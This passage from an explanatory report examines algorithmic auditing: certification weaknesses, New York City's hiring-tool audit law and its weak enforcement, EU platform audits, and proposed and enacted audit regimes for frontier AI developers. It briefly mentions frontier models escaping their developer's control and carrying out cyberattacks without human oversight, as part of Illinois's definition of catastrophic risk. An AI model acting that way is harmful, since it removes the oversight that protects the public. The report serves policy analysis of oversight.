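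Qualified assessors are scarce. Practitioners in *Going pro?* say the work requires technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, and one person seldom has all three in depth. Assurance firms in Britain told the government that they struggle to recruit such people. Most train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. In December 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hoped for a "thriving and effective" system within five years. With three months of that period left, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that the industry still had no agreed framework of skills and no professional body to set and uphold standards.

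Evidence that assurance prevents failures is also thin. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) describes a report that found limited evidence that current approaches, many of which rely on self-assessment, are effective. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that no definitive evidence shows which assurance activities work, or in what conditions, but they argue that this is no reason to wait.

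It is therefore still unclear whether certified organisations have fewer failures. To find out, researchers would need to compare their failures with those of similar uncertified organisations, and allow for the likelihood that careful companies are keener to get certified. There has been little time to collect such data, since the rules for certifiers date only from July 2025.

### Can a bad system have a good certificate?

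The main objection to certifying management is that an organisation can have all the right procedures and still run a harmful system. The benefits office could name a manager responsible for the program, hold a risk meeting every month, log each decision and publish a complaints procedure. A certifier could find all of this in order while the program kept refusing everyone on four-weekly pay.

Several of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed criticised ISO/IEC 42001, saying that such standards often check whether a procedure exists but not how well anyone carries it out. One auditor said that a company could meet some criteria with "the littlest amount" of work or with an enormous amount, and would be compliant either way. The interviewees accepted that good management should in theory reduce harm, but thought the connection weak when a company can comply superficially. The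 pass-or-fail rules proposed by Falco and colleagues could have the same weakness, because a developer could satisfy a rule that requires only a risk assessment by doing a careless one.

Defenders of management standards can reply that testing the product is not enough either. A developer may change its program the week after the test, and no practical amount of testing can rule out very rare failures. A large organisation may use hundreds of algorithms, too many for an outsider to test thoroughly. In each case the public depends on how the organisation behaves when no auditor is present. Robodebt supports this reply, because officials had evidence of the fault from the start but no procedure that forced somebody senior to act on it.

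The Australian departments did have some procedures. They obtained legal advice, ran a pilot and cooperated, at least formally, with the Ombudsman's investigation. A certifier would have learned little by checking only that these steps had taken place, but would have found the problem by asking to see the last ten tribunal rulings against the department and what officials had changed after each. Lam and colleagues include some of this in their criteria, which require evidence that the person responsible for a risk has carried out the duties of the post.

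In the office's assurance case, a certificate based on that kind of questioning would be reasonable evidence for the fourth sub-claim, that staff will notice and act on errors nobody predicted. It would not support the first two, which concern how often the program wrongly refuses people. Only tests and records of the program's decisions can support those.

The practitioners disagreed about whether to use the present standards while better ones develop. Some thought even an imperfect standard gives the field momentum and a shared direction. Others feared that assurance would become a symbolic exercise and lose credibility. The second group has the stronger case where buyers take a management certificate as proof that a product works, and the survey of public beliefs about certification suggests some will. A certifier could easily reduce that risk by stating plainly on the front of each certificate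 which systems it tested, if any.

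## What happened when laws required algorithms to be audited?

Most assurance is voluntary, so a company that suspects its system would fail can decline to have it examined. A law requiring audits should remove that choice. New York City was the first place in the world to require audits of commercial hiring software. Its law took effect in July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since checked how employers and the city responded.

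### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. Before using it, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants in each group, the share selected and the impact ratio. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them what characteristics it assesses. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

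The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer still hires the auditor. The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a manager's judgement. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted criteria is exempt.

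### The impact ratio

The law's central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. That is exactly the "four-fifths" threshold in federal guidelines, which generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method harms a group.

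The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls the line a rule of thumb. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question is whether a screening method measures what the job requires. Burrows adds that the Trump administration is attacking the "disparate impact" rules, which protect applicants from unfair barriers of this kind.

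When the groups are small, a ratio can cross the threshold by chance. If the tool in the example treated men and women alike, a gap of ten or more between them would still arise by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates as in the example, the gap would almost never arise by chance.

Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but does not require it to reach 0.8 or any other figure. In an invented example in the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median, compared with a quarter of the Asian women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

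For tools that give scores, the city has auditors count how many people in each group score above the median of all applicants, but an employer may interview far fewer than half of them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews the top 100 applicants, and they are 80 men and 20 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.25.

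A tool can have a correctly calculated ratio of 1.0, meaning it selects groups at the same rate, and still select the wrong people. The table gives an invented case in which half of each group is qualified.

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 25 |
| Qualified and rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 25 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 45 | 25 |

The tool selects 50 men and 50 women, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But it wrongly rejects half of the qualified women and only a tenth of the qualified men. For women, it does no better than a coin toss. The ratio also wouldn't reveal that a program rejects every two-column CV because it can't read the layout, as long as each group uses that layout equally often. To find errors like these, an auditor has to know who was qualified or test the tool directly.

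### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Those figures do not prove that any employer broke the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report where job seekers would not look, or sent its notices by email, as the law allows. It might also have decided that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law or are not covered by it.

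The exemption creates most of the difficulty. Two employers could buy the same software, and one might let its score outweigh everything else while the other says a manager's opinion counts for more. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant rejected by both can't tell which one that is. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers are exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. But the experiments on human review suggest that a manager who officially has the final say may just be approving the software's choices.

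Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. *Null Compliance* puts the largest possible fine for using a tool unlawfully all year at $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit with poor results might help someone bring one. Employers who commission audits could therefore keep poor results private, and the published audits would then make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

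In some cases, the absence of a published audit may mean the law worked. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had avoided the tools, though nobody was enforcing the law. Applicants may have gained if these employers had been using biased tools, but may have lost if the employers went back to biased human screeners, whom no law requires them to audit.

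### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, if stated, one type of job. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all of it would fall under the law.

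Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of 386 ratios in a smaller, earlier set of audits were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to place it in the 53%.

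Other details suggest that nobody was checking the reports. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. The law requires employers to state when they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86% of audits. They found 2024 reports from only about half of the employers and vendors that had published one in 2023, although a tool in continued use needs an audit every year.

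The data behind the ratios was often a bigger problem than the arithmetic. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have if every missing applicant belonged to it:

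lowest rate = selected / (applied + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 women and the most selected group has a rate of 50%, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's true rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool instead selected all 50, the women's rate would be 90 / 150, or 60%, and their ratio 1.2.

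When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

An employer can narrow the range without asking anyone for more information, because it knows which of the applicants with missing details the tool selected. If the tool selected 25 of the 50, the women's rate must be between 40 / 125 and 65 / 125, or 32% and 52%. With the same comparison rate of 50%, the ratio is between 0.64 and 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for people with missing details, which Local Law 144 does not require.

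Pooling data makes it harder to learn about a particular employer. Several employers that use the same tool can share one audit if each contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one employer, whose settings lead the tool to select 50 of the men and 20 of the women, a ratio of 0.4. The auditor combines these records with those of 4,900 men and 4,900 women who applied elsewhere, where the tool selected half of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and the employer can post it as its own result.

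Readers often cannot tell when different employers' reports rely on the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in the reports of different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, probably drew on the same analyses.

An employer without enough records may use "test data" instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. Some of this data had little to do with hiring. In at least one audit, the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, which treats all groups alike regardless of how the tool treats them. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Well-made test CVs could reveal more than an employer's records, as can the paired tests described earlier,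 but the city's rules require only an explanation of how the auditor obtained the data.

Companies nevertheless drew confident conclusions from these audits. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. There was no official pass mark, so auditors could set their own. One declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

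### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement and mostly waited for complaints. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lets people report an employer that has not carried out, or not published, a required audit. But a rejected applicant seldom knows whether the employer used a tool, let alone whether the tool's score outweighed every other criterion.

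In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. His staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused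 of breaking the law. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and wrote about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, including all those with silent duplicates.) The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted experts at the city's technology office, who were available to help.

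Nobody had confirmed these potential violations. But the review was an easy test for the department, because it took the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every company had published something. Even a perfect review of those companies would have missed every employer that ignored the law completely.

Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could investigate without one but rarely did. Gerchick and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper that they knew of no enforcement action.

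The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It resisted proposals to find out why so few people complain, search for unreported violations and fully investigate the violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

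The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says that his plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. He could therefore reverse the department's refusal, before his appointment, to look for unreported violations. The extra staff will make little difference to job applicants unless some are assigned to check employers that have published nothing.

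The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of automated tools. The study covers the city's own employees, so it will not show whether private employers comply.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, avoids null compliance by not letting companies decide whether they are covered. Article 37 requires yearly independent audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so anyone can tell when a required audit is missing.

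The auditors check whether a platform has met its duties under the Act, such as handling complaints about removed posts and assessing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create. The platform must give them access to the relevant data and premises. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the platform has a month to respond to their recommendations. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

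As in New York, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. It also bars auditors who sold the platform related services in the previous year, and no auditor may audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the Act became law, that auditors who depend on a few very large clients might still be lenient with them.

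In the first audit reports, published in late 2024, several of the largest platforms received a negative overall opinion. Their auditors found that they had met most of their duties, but failing a single duty is enough for a negative opinion. The reports were less helpful on the harder questions. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Where the Act uses a vague word such as "timely", auditors often relied on the platform's own definition.

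Large accountancy firms carried out most of these audits. Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that such firms' standard procedures, tight timetables and subcontractors could crowd out more ambitious testing of algorithms. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment without finding out whether the algorithm causes the harm the assessment describes. Critics see the same weakness in management certificates. Europe's law is therefore much better at making audits happen than at ensuring they test the algorithms.

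### How to write a better audit law

New York's experience suggests several changes. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register where each employer files its audit before using a tool. The register would make audits easy to find and stop employers from replacing last year's results at the same web address, as some did. But it would not end null compliance, because employers that consider themselves exempt would file nothing. To address this, those employers would also have to list the hiring tools they use and explain why any unaudited tool is exempt.

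Someone would have to check those entries. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a separate state audit, in which auditors noted that New York relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's latest list contains a record number of tools but may still be incomplete.

A threshold would give the results consequences. But if a ratio below 0.8 meant an automatic ban, employers would have a strong reason to pool their data with others' or look for a lenient auditor, and a small employer could lose a fair tool by chance. It would be safer for a low ratio to trigger further investigation, in which the employer must either show that the tool measures something the job requires or stop using it. The threshold would also need rules on missing data, since leaving out enough applicants can turn a failing ratio into a passing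 one.

Other states have chosen different remedies. Illinois now prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut drew on laws such as New York's but left out the audit requirement. From October 2027, its employers must tell applicants about the tools they use, and a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider evidence of bias testing. This gives employers a reason to test, but applicants still have to discover any discrimination themselves.

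New York City's law places its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors that hold the training data and control the model. Wright and colleagues point out that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A state or national law could require vendors to test their tools and give auditors access to them, while each employer tests how its own settings affect its own applicants. A vendor could then correct a fault for every customer at once. Fisher Phillips describes proposals in the New York state legislature that would go further and let applicants sue vendors and developers.

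None of this would achieve much if the regulator waited for complaints. Three years after Local Law 144 took effect, New York still has no estimate of what share of the employers that have published nothing are breaking the law. The regulator could get one by picking 100 of these employers at random and requiring each to show which tools it uses and how. If 30 turned out to need an audit, the regulator could estimate that between about 21% and 39% of the whole group were breaking the law.

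## Who should audit the developers of the most capable models, and who checks the auditors?

New York City's hiring law has auditors examine one tool at a time and report whom it selects. That approach would reveal little about a frontier developer, whose model may rank job applicants for one customer and write software for another. Some of the most serious failures also happen where customers can't see them. Thieves could steal the model, or the company's own engineers could give it access to important systems before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

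Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which people judge a whole company from a test of one part. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. The developer's control of that risk also depends on whether some customers can use the model without its filters, how well the company guards its copies of the model, and whether a manager who wanted more tests could have delayed the release. To check these things, the auditor needs access to the company's records and staff.

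Their proposal therefore covers a developer's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as false medical information, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, they would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

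The proposal applies to developers whose models are at most a year behind the best and who do not release them for others to copy. It leaves out companies that only build products on somebody else's model, because improving a widely used model benefits every product built on it. A hiring tool built on an audited model would still need its own audit.

Brundage and colleagues prefer outside auditors partly because a company racing to release a model may press its safety staff to approve it early. Outsiders also find faults that insiders miss. Brundage and colleagues cite British and American government testers, who found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But if only careful companies pay for audits, careless ones save the money and can still advertise their models as safe.

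Some of the paper's contributors would gain work from its recommendations. They include staff of the testing company UL Solutions and of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess frontier models.

### What the AI Assurance Levels mean

The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor checked, not how safe the developer is, so a developer that did badly in a Level 2 audit could still be safer than one that did well in a Level 1 audit.

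At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. At Level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and considers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier developers in general and Level 2, in the near term, for the leading ones. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company as well as honest mistakes. Nobody can yet carry out audits at Level 3 or 4, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them possible.

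Auditors get more access at higher levels. It may include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, the minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. Suppose a developer claims it has no model more dangerous than those it has disclosed. A Level 1 auditor might test the disclosed models and accept the company's word that there are no others. A Level 2 auditor might also read internal records and question engineers. To rule out a lie, an auditor would need to account for the company's computing power and show that none of it was used to train an undisclosed model.

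Besides on-site work under confidentiality terms, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then also have to test that system, particularly if the developer built it.

Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions changed. An audit of a model's safeguards might expire when the developer replaced the model, while a finding about how the board handles risk could last longer.

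### The Illinois, California and Virginia laws

Illinois was the first US state to require safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

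The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Small errors repeated across thousands of cases do not count, so the definition would not cover a frontier model that ran another Robodebt, where the harm would come from hundreds of thousands of separate debts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine such errors too.

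The auditor checks whether the company has published the required documents and followed its own framework. The act lists ten topics that a framework must address, but lets the company set the danger thresholds and choose its precautions. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a framework that commits it to little.

The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. It may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any significant departures and assesses its internal controls.

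Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The act gives these officials no explicit right to the full report. But it exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some.

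A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas Europe's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%.

Illinois has partly avoided New York's problem of null compliance. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone will be able to check whether a listed company has published an audit. A developer can follow federal rules instead if the agency finds them at least substantially equivalent, including on audits, but so far these exist only as proposals in Congress.

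California regulates the auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. The governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", private bodies the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove those that fall short, for instance because of a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

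SB 813 states that developers and users of AI do not have to hire a verification organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system was audited, but the audit does not settle the case. The act sets no fines for developers, and a verification organisation's main risk is losing its status.

The companion law creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. They may not audit their own work, and must keep their evidence for ten years. Their reports must describe what they could not examine and any gaps in their access, which should make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a complete one. But the report goes to the audited company, and the act does not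 require the company to publish it.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The agency investigates when it receives a complaint, as New York's consumer department mostly did. Complaints may work better here, because an audit firm's employees can see what happened and the act protects those who report misconduct. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the act would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

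Virginia has only commissioned a study, and its law places no duties on AI companies. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required that commission to examine whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible and, if it recommended one, whether the state should license them. The governor approved the act on 8 April 2026, with effect from 1 July, according to the bill's FastDemocracy page, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026.

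| Measure | Main requirement | Key date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | Loss of recognised status |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
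| Virginia HB 797 | Study of verification and licensing | Report due 1 November 2026 | None |
| White House commitment | Voluntary controls and outside audits | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

Illinois's audit duty begins awkwardly early, on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's register must open. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the industry has not yet agreed on standards for frontier safety. The first auditors will therefore greatly influence what counts as an adequate audit.

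The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The coalition campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the Illinois and California bills. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

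### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

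Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding stricter rules, and a company seldom knows what happens inside a competitor.

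The board committee is the most promising part because directors can overrule the chief executive, whereas an audit report that reaches only the safety team may change nothing if that team cannot delay a product. Illinois requires no such committee. But there is no penalty for breaking the commitment, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could hire another auditor or abandon the commitment and face only bad publicity.

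### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have gone further than any law yet requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

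In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators based at a company can learn things that visitors miss. They can follow an internal argument about whether a warning sign matters and see who wins it, while a team that comes for a week to test a finished model sees what the company has prepared.

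The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate. American bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. METR works at Anthropic with the company's agreement and has no power to order changes. Its influence comes mainly from what it can publish, so the rules on redaction matter a great deal.

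Some redactions protect the public, for example by removing instructions for defeating a safeguard, but others could spare the company embarrassment, and a reader cannot tell which is which from a blacked-out page. Illinois will require companies to describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish under the act. Embedded evaluators could adopt the same practice and say publicly when they think a redaction is unjustified. A long delay can also do damage if the report appears after millions of people have started using the model.

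Evaluators who work alongside the people they inspect can become reluctant to challenge them. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found that its bank supervisors had become too deferential to the banks, even though they were public employees with strong legal powers. It would help to have colleagues outside the company review the evaluators' conclusions, and to rotate the evaluators every year or two, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

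### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Suppose a developer has a serious weakness, and each of five auditors would independently have an 80% chance of reporting it. If someone assigns one of them at random, the weakness goes unreported 20% of the time. But even if all five are honest, the chance that at least one would overlook the weakness is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and a developer that can sound out all five before hiring may be able to pick one who would.

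The best evidence on how to prevent it comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment there. Gujarat required many polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under that system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did.

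The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then remeasured some of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, the auditors in this group also earned more for accurate readings.

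Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to act on the more honest reports. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

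Paying auditors from a central fund would transfer easily to AI. Illinois plans to charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its law and could collect audit fees the same way. The state would choose the auditor and set the fee, while the industry still paid. Neither Illinois nor California has done this. Both forbid paying auditors according to the result, but an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the client to hire it again next year.

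Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do much the same work. Only a few companies build frontier models, and few organisations can assess them. An auditor drawn at random might lack the right expertise or have close ties to a rival. A regulator could still choose each developer's auditor from a short list of qualified candidates and change the auditor every few years.

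Checking the auditors is harder too. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An auditor who concludes that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework is making a judgement with which a competent colleague might disagree in good faith. The large number of readings also made checking easier in Gujarat. If inspectors repeat one reading in five at random, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of an auditor's ten falsified readings. If they review one AI audit in five at random, and an auditor signs one misleading report a year, there is an 80% chance that they will not review it.

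There are so few audits of frontier developers that a regulator could review all of them. It could also test auditors by giving them a model with a hidden weakness that the regulator already knows about and seeing whether they find it, much as a benefits office can plant errors in the cases its reviewers check.

Brundage and colleagues want a permanent "auditor of auditors", similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The accounting board's record suggests that even a mature profession needs such checks. Its staff reported serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although the board tends to pick riskier audits.

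Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditors and developers in either direction. California adopted only part of the last idea in AB 1405. A person who had material responsibility for a system at the audited company must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

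### Audit washing

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it lends credibility to a system that has not earned it. They call this "audit washing", after the "greenwashing" of companies that exaggerate their care for the environment. They propose specifying who performs an audit, what it covers, why it is done and which standards apply.

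A frontier developer could engage in audit washing without saying anything false. It could write an undemanding framework, follow it, receive a clean report under the Illinois act and advertise its models as "independently audited for safety". The act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but each of those words would be defensible. Customers might assume that the auditor had tested the models, when it had mainly checked whether the company followed its own framework.

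Illinois could reduce this risk by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before each major release. Until then, the most informative parts of an audit report may be the auditor's recommendations and any details that show how demanding the framework is.

### Could private companies regulate AI developers?
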